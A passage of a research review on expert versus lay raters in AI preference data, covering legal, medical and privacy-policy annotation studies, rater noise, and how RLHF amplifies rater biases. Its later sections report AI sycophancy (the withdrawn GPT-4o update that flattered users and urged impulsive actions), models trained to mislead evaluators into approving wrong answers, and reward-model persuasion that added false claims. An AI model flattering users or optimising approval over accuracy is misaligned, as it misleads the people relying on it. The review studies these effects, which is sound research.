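The study's lawyers agreed more about the relevant facts in cases that had divided the judges (kappa 0.34) than in cases that had not (0.22). Xu and colleagues suggest that the law in the divided cases may have since become settled. Another possibility is that everyone could see which facts mattered, and the judges disagreed about what followed from them.

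Xu and colleagues also report that the two lawyers agreed more about the facts when they predicted different outcomes. The lawyers said they may have picked the same facts but interpreted them differently. However, the paper's description of its coding gives the higher kappa, 0.34, for cases where the predictions were the same. One of these statements must be wrong, so this result cannot show that lawyers who agree on the facts still reach different conclusions.

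A later study of the same court, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), shows how much work it takes lawyers to adopt a shared standard. Four legal experts labeled twelve pilot decisions over several rounds. After each round, they discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines, for example to define when a passage "supports" a conclusion.

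The disagreement in that study's title is between a lawyer and software. One expert highlighted the facts that supported a violation in ten cases, and two automated methods did the same. A second expert then judged all three sets. In nine of the ten cases, this expert found that one method's highlights neither supported the outcome nor gave enough information to decide it. The same was true of the other method's highlights in seven cases. Many of the automated highlights were fragments such as isolated dates. Because the two experts never highlighted the same case independently, the study does not measure how well lawyers agree.

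### Do lay people read a legal text as lawyers do?

Privacy policies offer the most direct comparison, because lay and legally trained readers have answered the same questions about the same documents. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (2015), Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues asked privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and crowdworkers nine questions on what the policies said about collecting, using and keeping personal data.

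The three groups understood some practices the same way, particularly data collection and deletion. They differed most over whether a company shares data with others. Experts disagreed on this both with one another and with the other two groups. Studying law or policy therefore did not lead the students to agree with the experts. The study covered only six policies, so its results may depend on how a few companies worded theirs.

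The following year, *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies*, by Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, reported a larger comparison. Five graduate students with a background in law and public policy answered nine questions about each of 26 policies, and ten crowdworkers per policy answered the same questions. The researchers counted a group's answer as settled if at least 80% of its members gave it.

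When the crowdworkers and the students both had a settled answer, they gave the same one 96% of the time. But the crowdworkers had no settled answer for 103 of the 234 combinations of policy and question, and the students had none for 54.

| Question about the policy | Students had no settled answer (of 26) | Crowdworkers had no settled answer (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Collects contact information? | 0 | 1 |
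| Collects financial information? | 1 | 9 |
| Collects location? | 4 | 12 |
| Collects health information? | 0 | 0 |
| Shares contact information? | 17 | 23 |
| Shares financial information? | 19 | 20 |
| Shares location? | 5 | 22 |
| Shares health information? | 1 | 2 |
| Deletes data? | 7 | 14 |

The 96% figure therefore applies to the easier questions. Questions about data sharing account for most of the unsettled answers in both groups, as Reidenberg and colleagues' results would suggest. Policies often spread this information across sections. One may promise not to share data while a later one lists exceptions, and a reader who misses the exceptions will give the wrong answer.

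The table also helps distinguish ambiguous text from lay misreading. On financial information, the students were divided about as often as the crowdworkers, so the policies or the answer options were probably unclear to everyone. On location, the students settled on an answer for 21 policies and the crowdworkers for only four. For 20 of those 21 policies, the students answered that the policy was unclear or did not address the question. Lay readers may find it hard to conclude that a long legal document doesn't answer a question.

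The threshold is slightly easier to reach for a group of five, which needs four matching answers, than for a group of ten, which needs eight. This explains little of the difference between the groups. If every reader had an 82% chance of giving the most common answer, a group of five would reach the threshold 78% of the time and a group of ten 74%.

Lowering the threshold for crowdworkers to 70% gave the researchers more usable answers, but the match with the students fell to 87%. The students resembled the middle group in Reidenberg and colleagues' study, whose readings differed from the experts', so agreement with the students is not the same as agreement with experienced privacy lawyers.

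People who agree on these questions about what a document says may still disagree about which answer in a preference pair is better. For example, a lawyer and a tenant could read a lease identically but prefer different explanations of it.

### Would lay people rather follow an AI model or a lawyer?

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) collected 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. GPT-4o and three lawyers answered them. Lay people in the UK then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

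| | Participants | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeated | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |

In the first two experiments, people were more willing to act on the AI advice than on the lawyers' advice when they didn't know who had written it. When they knew, the difference was not statistically significant. In a third experiment, people could tell the AI advice from the lawyers' advice better than chance.

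The preference is real but small. The repeat experiment had new participants but used the same advice, from the same three lawyers on the same 18 questions. The lawyers worked for free and were told to be brief, so their answers may not represent what a paying client would get.

Lawyers did not rate the advice in this study, so it cannot show that the two groups disagree, but the answers suggest where they might. One user was building a metal fence, but the council had refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or color. There are exceptions for places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right, GPT-4o's advice could have led the user to give up a fence they were entitled to build, and a lay rater could easily miss that error.

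### When lay views of consent differ from the law

In other cases, lay people understand all the facts and still reach a different conclusion from the law. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) describes an experiment by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers in which a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. The clerk lies about what the item is in one version and about the points in the other.

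Participants rated the lie about the points as more important to the customer than the lie about the item (6.31 against 5.46 out of 7). Yet they thought the customer had consented more when the lie was about the points (4.72 against 3.68). This is roughly the reverse of the standard legal view, which holds that a lie undermines consent when it matters to the decision.

A study of negligence found a similar difference. Lay people blamed someone for skipping a precaution about 5 points more on a 21-point scale if 90% of people took it than if 10% did. Whether the precaution was cheap or expensive changed their ratings by only 1.1 points, which could have been chance. Legal and economic texts treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but put more weight on whether the precaution was worth its cost.

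These experiments compare lay people's judgments with legal doctrine, which practicing lawyers may not follow perfectly when they judge a case. Arbel also mentions research in which ordinary consumers and elite legal professionals judged hidden contract fees differently. The consumers considered such fees more enforceable than fair.

Lay people are not always wrong when they disagree with lawyers. Many legal rules depend on what a reasonable person would do or understand, and scholars disagree about whether this means what ordinary people actually think or what they ought to think. Lay raters' reactions are evidence when a user asks whether an advertisement is misleading. But when the question is whether a court would enforce a fee, raters who rely on their own sense of what is enforceable could reward an answer that is legally wrong.

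### How are legal reward data made now?

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) introduced LegalRewardBench, which has 1,220 legal preference pairs and uses a language model instead of human raters. It starts from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a legal handbook.

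The researchers gave four language models each question along with ten passages, which included the supporting passage in only half of the cases. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then labeled each of the 2,400 answers for whether it attempted to answer the question, whether the passages supported it, and whether it was correct and complete.

A fixed rule turned these labels into preferences. If the supporting passage was missing, a refusal beat any attempt to answer. If it was present, an attempted answer beat a refusal, and the rule then compared support from the passages, correctness and completeness, in that order, until it found a difference that decided the winner. About two thirds of the 3,600 possible comparisons had no difference and were left out.

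The order of the criteria reflects a judgment about what makes a good legal answer. Under this rule, an answer that follows the passages faithfully but gets the law wrong ranks above a correct answer that the passages only partly support. A developer may want this in a system meant to rely on its documents, but a lawyer or client might well prefer the correct answer.

Franzone and colleagues repeated the labeling with three other LLM judges. The resulting preferences matched the original ones on 91.7% of pairs and reversed only 1.2%. The LLM judges were far more consistent than the law graduates who compared arguments, but they answered much narrower questions and had a reference answer to check against. They could also agree because they all make the same mistake.

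Training on a mix of legal and general pairs improved accuracy on the benchmark by up to 25.6 percentage points. Accuracy here means choosing the answer that GPT-OSS-120B's labels favored under the fixed rule. Models trained mostly on Victoria's criminal law also improved by up to 16.2 points on questions about American housing law, so some of what they learned seems to apply outside Victoria.

#### Can LLM judges stand in for lawyers?

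Results from the legal studies are mixed. Fan and colleagues compared a panel of three LLM judges with each of their exam graders in turn. On 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, the panel's score was closer than the grader's to the average of the other two graders. This is good evidence that the panel can produce a typical grade, but the comparison also favors moderate scores. A consistently strict grader will be far from the other two even if all three rank the answers identically.

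Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for compliance with the AI Act had a weighted kappa of 0.863 with the median of the three human scores. This is not comparable to the alpha of 0.651 among the human raters, because a median is less noisy than a single person's rating.

LLM judges did worse at deciding whether highlighted facts were enough to establish a human rights violation. Without examples to learn from, Namazov and colleagues' three LLM judges had kappas between −0.03 and 0.40 with the expert, but these were older open models judging only 30 sets of highlights. When ranking arguments by persuasiveness, Suttle and Lillis's LLM judges consistently put GPT-4o's last, which neither law graduate did.

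Models may also share lay people's views of the law. Arbel found that models judged hidden fees more like consumers than like elite legal professionals. But Arbel was testing whether models could imitate ordinary people and, in many of the article's experiments, instructed them to do so. The same models might judge differently if told to apply the law.

#### The missing comparison

Researchers could start comparing lawyers' and lay people's preferences using existing material. Schneiders and colleagues have published all 18 of their questions with both answers, so lawyers could rate the advice that lay people have already rated. Suttle and Lillis have released their AI-written arguments, so lay people could choose between the same 180 pairs as the law graduates. Neither set would be enough to train a reward model. Eighteen pairs would give only a rough estimate of how often the groups differ,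 and the 180 pairs contain courtroom arguments, not advice to a client.

A larger dataset would need at least two lawyers and two lay people to rate every pair of responses, similar to MultiPref's mix of expert and non-expert raters for general chat. The lawyers would need to be qualified in the relevant jurisdiction. The dataset should also record whether each lawyer found a legal error, to separate disagreements caused by missed errors from those caused by differences in what people want from advice.

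## Are experts more consistent than lay raters, and why do raters disagree?

Experts are not always more consistent than lay raters. In the health-related study that measured both groups, trained raters agreed with each other much more than lay people did. General chat data show no such gap, and there seem to be no figures on how consistently lay people rate legal answers.

| Field and measure | Two experts | Two lay raters | Expert and lay rater |
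|---|---|---|---|
| General chat: same label on a MultiPref pair | 49.9% | 40–55% (estimate) | 76.4%, only where each group was unanimous |
| Medicine: chance-corrected agreement on emotional-support replies | 0.40–0.80 | 0.08–0.29 | 0.41–0.53, between group averages |
| Law: more persuasive of two arguments | 56%, kappa 0.12 | no figure | no figure |

Readers can compare figures within a row of the table but not down a column, because each row has its own task and measure. However, the 76.4% for chat is not comparable with the other two figures in its row, because Jha calculated it only for pairs on which both groups were unanimous. On every other pair, at most two of the four possible expert-crowdworker comparisons can match. Over the whole dataset, an expert and a crowdworker therefore agree between 21% and 57% of the time, which is too wide a range to show whether the groups have different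 standards.

The medical row comes from Chi and colleagues, and its ranges cover soothing, reframing and endorsement. They measured agreement with a quadratically weighted kappa for trained raters and an ICC for lay raters, which are nearly equivalent. The confidence intervals for trained and lay raters don't overlap for soothing (0.58 to 0.90 and 0.15 to 0.44), but they do for endorsement (0.04 to 0.64 and −0.01 to 0.19). Practice may explain some of the gap, since each trained rater coded 60 replies and each lay participant saw only three.

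The legal figure comes from two law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's study. Wilson and colleagues studied a different task, interpreting privacy policies. Their law and policy students settled on an answer to 77% of the questions, while their crowdworkers did so for 56%.

### Do the same items divide everyone?

Low agreement may come from the items rather than the raters. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with yes-or-no questions about political texts, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security issue. They took the questions from 14 published studies and gave the same written instructions to 13 language models, 165 crowdworkers and themselves, three PhD students.

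For two of the studies, they also recruited five specialists with doctorates in political science who worked on the studies' topics. Each specialist labeled 20 texts: the ten that the language models agreed on most and the ten they agreed on least.

| Who agrees with whom | Texts the models found easy | Texts that split the models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 93% | 60% |
| PhD students with one another | 93% | 60% |
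| Specialists with PhD students | 90% | 56% |
| Crowdworkers with one another | 60% | 66% |
| Specialists with crowdworkers | 68% | 66% |

The specialists were no more consistent than the PhD students, and both groups had trouble with the same texts. This suggests that the difficulty came from the texts or the instructions, and that expertise did not resolve it. However, the sample is small, and PhD students in political science are not typical lay people.

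Crowdworkers, by contrast, agreed on only 60% of the easy texts, where chance would produce 50%, so much of their disagreement there probably came from inattention or trouble applying the instructions. Across all 14 studies, however, their disagreement rate was about 14 percentage points higher on texts where the models disagreed. Experts may therefore be more consistent than crowdworkers on easy items but not on hard ones, in which case a dataset of mostly close pairs would hide their advantage.

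More carefully selected crowd workers seem to have trouble with the same sentences as experts. In *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015), workers identified which of four types of relationship a biomedical sentence described. Of the 168 who took an entrance quiz, 32 passed. When all three experts had agreed, the crowd's average agreement score was 92%, and its top answer matched the experts' in all 20 cases. When only two experts had agreed, the score fell to 50%, and the crowd's top answer matched the published one in 23 of 40 cases.

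Similar evidence for AI answers is weaker. Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench's physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. This result follows partly from how they measured an answer's quality. They used the share of physicians who approved it, and a share near 50% requires disagreement. When they left each case out of its own quality measure, quality explained 3% of the variation in disagreement.

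### Four causes and a test for each

An item can be hard because it contains a hidden error or leaves something out. Raters can also disagree about an easy item if they want different things from an answer. If two physicians choose different answers to a question about a painkiller, there are four likely reasons, and each predicts a different response to a follow-up test.

| Cause | In the painkiller example | Test | Result that would identify it |
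|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | One physician missed a wrong dose | Point out the correct dose | That physician changes their choice |
| Unclear question | Each imagined a different patient | Add the patient's age and other medication | The two physicians now agree |
| Different standards | One values completeness, the other brevity | Ask about each quality separately, then overall | They agree on the qualities but not on the winner |
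| Inconsistency over time | One would choose differently next week | Repeat the pair later, hiding the first choice | That physician contradicts the earlier choice |

The tests for mistakes and unclear questions need a control group that rates the same pair again without new information. Otherwise, a physician who would have changed their rating anyway looks like one who corrected an error.

On one of their 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues tested how an unclear question affects agreement. They rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then labeled the same texts again. Krippendorff's alpha among the three PhD students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The students had written the new rules and seen the texts before, which probably helped. But agreement between the students and most of the recent language models also rose, and the models had no such advantage.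 Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

Physicians also agree very well when the question is precise. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and judged whether the AI model had given in to the patient, with a kappa of 0.94. The three psychiatrists, by contrast, agreed very little on open-ended advice because their priorities differed. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed more when a prompt lacked context, but nobody tested whether adding the missing details would make them agree more.

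In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) developed a way to detect differences in reviewers' standards, using reviews submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers score a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation, then give an overall rating. Kitch and Shah estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three scores into a rating, assuming only that a higher score never lowers it. They then measured how far each reviewer's rating was from the one this estimate predicts. Under a simplified model of how the conference selects papers, nearly 16% of decisions would change if every rating matched the prediction.

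Not all departures from the formula reflect different standards. A reviewer may depart from it because of a passing mood, or because papers of different quality can get the same score on a coarse scale. Different standards would be the more likely explanation if the same reviewer departed in the same direction on many papers. The method could be applied to AI answers if raters scored accuracy, clarity and safety as well as choosing a winner.

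Statistical models can separate some of these causes without a new test, but only by making assumptions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), for example, allows for errors by distinguishing a rater's stable set of responses from the set they record. It assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate, which would be a poor assumption for a dataset that mixes experts with crowdworkers.

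### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, divides disagreement another way, which Borgohain and Mariathas applied to HealthBench. Level noise is a constant difference between raters, as when one physician is stricter than another about everything. Pattern noise is a rater's lasting reaction to particular cases. For example, a physician who is usually lenient may be strict about antibiotics. Occasion noise is whatever would change if the same person judged the same case again.

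These terms fit the model of scores given earlier, with its last part split in two. The score that rater $j$ gives answer $i$ on occasion $t$ is

$$x_{ijt} = \mu + r_i + c_j + p_{ij} + o_{ijt}$$

where $\mu$ and $r_i$ are the overall average and the answer's real quality, as before, $c_j$ is level noise, $p_{ij}$ is pattern noise and $o_{ijt}$ is occasion noise. Since $c_j$ cancels when the same rater compares two answers, reward models trained on comparisons are mostly exposed to pattern and occasion noise.

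Noise in a rating does not mean that the rater is wrong. Pattern noise includes differences in standards as well as gaps in knowledge, since a physician who doesn't know about a drug interaction will miss it every time. A slip of attention is occasion noise. A developer can remove occasion noise by averaging the same physician's repeated ratings of the same case, but the pattern noise will remain.

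In HealthBench, level noise accounts for 2.4% of the variance in labels, and pattern and occasion noise together account for about 61%. Separating the two would require physicians to grade the same answers more than once. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, based on the study of pathologists' repeat diagnoses, that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the variance their model leaves unexplained. Occasion noise would then account for 16 to 33 of the 61 percentage points, and pattern noise for the remaining 28 to 45. But pathologists examining tissue may be more or less consistent than physicians grading chatbot answers.

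### What Zhang and colleagues' ten categories show

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement by reading 100 pairs of answers with diverging preferences from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check how well they agreed on the categories.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
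|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or nonsensical content | 14% | 24% |

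The percentages add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2 because a pair can belong to several categories. Refusals are a more common source of disagreement in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from a dataset designed to test harmlessness. One would most expect experts and lay people to differ over complexity, since this category covers answers written for readers with different levels of knowledge. It applies to only 10% of the disputed pairs in each dataset, but the figures do not show which raters preferred which answer.

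The table only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' view that errors cause less of the disagreement than individual preferences do, because the researchers inferred raters' reasons from the answers instead of asking them. If a rater chose a longer answer without noticing a false claim in it, a researcher might record the cause as length. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

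A larger problem is that the taxonomy has no category for a rater who would have chosen differently on another day. Two answers almost always differ in length or format, so a careful reader can find a plausible reason even for a random choice. The only way to measure how often raters would change their choice is to have them rate the same pair again.

### Do people choose the same answer twice?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

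| First choice | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

An unclear question is an unlikely explanation here, because the participants judged answers to their own questions. The researchers had also selected pairs whose answers differed substantially. Some of the 24 mismatches may be changes to "about the same" rather than reversals. The gap between strong and slight preferences fits common sense, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. The researchers still dropped the slight preferences, and trained and tested their reward model on 291 pairs with strong ones.

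The 68% is also a useful yardstick for agreement between different people. Suppose that a rater who leans towards A picks it 80% of the time. Ignoring ties, the chance of picking the same answer on two independent occasions is

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Two people who both lean towards A to that degree would also agree 68% of the time. So if two raters agree on 68% of pairs and each agrees with themselves on 68%, their disagreement is no evidence that they have different standards. A study that reports only agreement between raters therefore can't show how much of their disagreement would remain if they rated the same pairs again.

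Experts can be inconsistent too. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine researchers and IT professionals who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one.

These figures do not show that experts are less consistent than the ChatGPT users. Repeating an exact score is harder than preferring the same answer, and a one-point change may not change which of two proposals an expert prefers. Lin and colleagues do not say how many scores were repeated, but all three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so as few as eight scores may have been repeated.

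The same study suggests that experts find it hard to explain how they judge. Lin and colleagues adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, using a description of the expert's background and a few example scores. Adding the expert's own account of their criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The researchers conclude that the experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they cannot easily put into words.

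That is plausible, but the model may also have been too weak to use the criteria, or the editing method may not have suited them. The experts also wrote their accounts after scoring the proposals, so they may have described standards that they had since changed or had not applied. In any case, an expert's written criteria are not a reliable substitute for that expert's judgments.

### Do some ratings reflect no preference at all?

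Some raters may be inconsistent because they had no opinion to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is common in RLHF data. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people often answer questions about political issues on which they hold no stable view. They call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention but which still reflect something they care about.

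The researchers used data from PRISM, where some people scored the same answer more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

The 57% covers only cases chosen for their inconsistency. Raters scored 683 pairs of identical or very similar items, and in 136 pairs (20%) the same person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. If 57% of those were non-attitudes, they would make up about 11% of all the pairs. That estimate is uncertain because the researchers classified a rating as a non-attitude when the content seemed to offer no basis for a preference. Their finding that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content were non-attitudes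 therefore follows largely from the definition.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that wording affects ratings of harm. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between prompts with the same meaning. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6% of prompts, because consistent raters tended to see more harm.

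The scale may partly explain that last result. A rater who scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, however carelessly they rate. Filtering for consistency could therefore remove careless raters as well as those with moderate views.

The three-day test counts against the strongest version of the argument, that people had no preferences at all. If that were true, they would have chosen the same answer at most about half the time, and 51 or more matches out of 75 would be very unlikely. But the result cannot show how many individual choices were made without a preference. Agreement would be 68% if people chose one answer 80% of the time on every pair, or if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64%.

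Asking raters a third time would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that all three choices would match 52% of the time. With a fourth rating, all four would match 41% of the time under weak leanings and 44% under the mixture, but a study would need thousands of pairs to detect that difference reliably. It would be much easier to ask raters how sure they are, or to let them say that they have no preference.

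Repetition also cannot detect every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" may each be perfectly consistent. They would keep disagreeing because they were answering different questions. A developer would have to ask them what they thought the word meant to discover this.

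## What does a model learn when one group's ratings train it?

A model trained on one group's ratings learns to produce what that group rewards, including anything its raters mistake for quality. In the clearest case, which involved ordinary users, OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered people and attributed the problem partly to users' thumbs-up ratings. Experts' ratings can also train a useful reward model, but experts have biases too. No published experiment appears to have trained the same model once on expert labels and once on lay labels.

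### How a small bias grows

Suppose users state false beliefs, and 55% of the time raters prefer an answer that endorses the belief to one that corrects it. An accurate reward model scores the endorsing answer higher by $\log(0.55/0.45)\approx0.20$. By the formula given earlier, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^{0.20/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference model endorsed 30% of false beliefs, the trained model endorses 34% with $\beta=1$ and 76% with $\beta=0.1$.

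Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that does so and 0 for one that doesn't. At the optimum, training changes the rate of sycophancy by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

where both terms are calculated over the reference model's answers. The same formula works for any other feature, such as length, a confident tone or a disclaimer that psychiatrists like. The change also depends on what the model did before. If the reference model endorsed only 1% of false beliefs, the same 55% preference with $\beta=0.1$ would raise that to just 7%.

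Light training can hide the problem. Suppose raters compare one correction with each of ten endorsing answers. They prefer nine of these to the correction 55% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is plainly dangerous, only 5% of the time. The tenth answer's score is so low that the endorsing answers average below the correction, so training with a very heavy penalty for departing from the original model makes endorsement slightly rarer. With a lighter penalty, the dangerous answer almost disappears, the other nine become more likely relative to the correction, and endorsement becomes more common.

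Shapira and colleagues also tested existing public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. When they had a language model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, adding more candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The effect of optimization therefore depends on what the reward model learned. The experiment did not compare rater pools, so it cannot show whether reward models trained on experts' labels would have favored the mistake on fewer prompts.

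The researchers conjecture that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it. They did not test this, but chat arenas and thumbs-up buttons both collect ratings from the people who wrote the prompts.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

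The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

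This fits the mechanism above, but it isn't a controlled test because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI gave no results for a version with the thumbs ratings alone, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's expert testers were experienced model designers on its own staff, not domain experts. Some of them said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' positive signals and later called that decision wrong.

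User approval thus influenced both training and the decision to launch. If users reward flattery, a trial that measures whether they like the model will not reveal that it has become too flattering. The testers' doubts were vague, but they did not depend on user approval.

### Does lay feedback make models less accurate?

One experiment seemed to show that training on one group's ratings makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. One of their reward models was trained on Chatbot Arena users' votes. After the small model's training, its approval rate among human evaluators with three minutes per question rose by 9.4 percentage points, although its accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers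 they approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the earlier paper's setup. The code cut each story so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model never saw the story. With full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

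The critique also has limits, since it reruns only one of the three original setups and does not repeat the human evaluation. With the stories cut again but the newer model kept, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but perhaps not all of the original result.

A reward model without access to the story, much like a patient who cannot check a drug dose, can only reward an argument for sounding right. With access to the story, a reward model based on general human preferences helped the language model become more accurate. Lay preferences therefore need not reduce accuracy, and the risk that they will is probably greatest where raters cannot check the facts.

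*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which crowdworkers in the UK discussed politics with a language model. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people would change their opinions. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For comparison, the researchers trained other models to imitate the most persuasive conversations.

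| Method, on two open models | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choose replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 points |

The reward model favored replies with more factual claims, about one extra per conversation, and a slightly larger share of the claims were wrong. The errors were probably a side effect, because when the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The reward model added an average of only 0.63 points of persuasion to commercial models that developers had already trained heavily.

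The target in this study was a change of opinion, which differs from approval because people can approve of a reply that doesn't persuade them. The study also had no expert group, so it can't show whether political scientists would have been harder to persuade with a wrong claim, or just as easy to persuade with a different wrong claim.

Lay approval may also lead to errors more indirectly, through warmth. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. Lay people rate supportive health answers highly and miss some of the endorsements that trained raters notice, so their ratings could plausibly make a model both warmer and less accurate. But the study trained for warmth directly and did not test whether lay ratings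 would have the same effect.

### What scientists' ratings taught a reward model

The largest experiment with expert labels concerns research ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose hypotheses based on the background of recent papers. The papers' authors then rated five hypotheses each, from 1 to 9, for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, producing 25,139 sets of ratings.

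The researchers turned each scientist's ratings into preference pairs and trained reward models with a Bradley–Terry loss that includes a margin, much as Meta did for Llama 2:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-\lambda m\right)$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two ratings, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters. They then checked on held-out pairs how often the reward models picked the idea that a scientist had rated higher.

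| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Three leading general reward models | 47–51% | 50–53% | 51–55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, choosing directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The general reward models did little better than chance, so what they had learned about good answers did not include what scientists value in an idea. The LLM judge's low scores in the fourth row are partly an artifact, because it often gave both ideas the same middling score and the test had no ties. The judge did much better when asked to choose between the two ideas, though its choices changed with the order and wording of the question. The biology model scored 3 to 8 points higher than the judge did on this version, but it was tested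 only on biology.

#### Why 61% is a weak yardstick

Bao and colleagues compare these results with peer review. They find that reviewers across 46 conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, and conclude that their reward models exceed this level. But the two tasks have little in common, because the conference reviewers gave overall scores to full papers, mostly in machine learning, while the scientists rated short ideas on one quality at a time.

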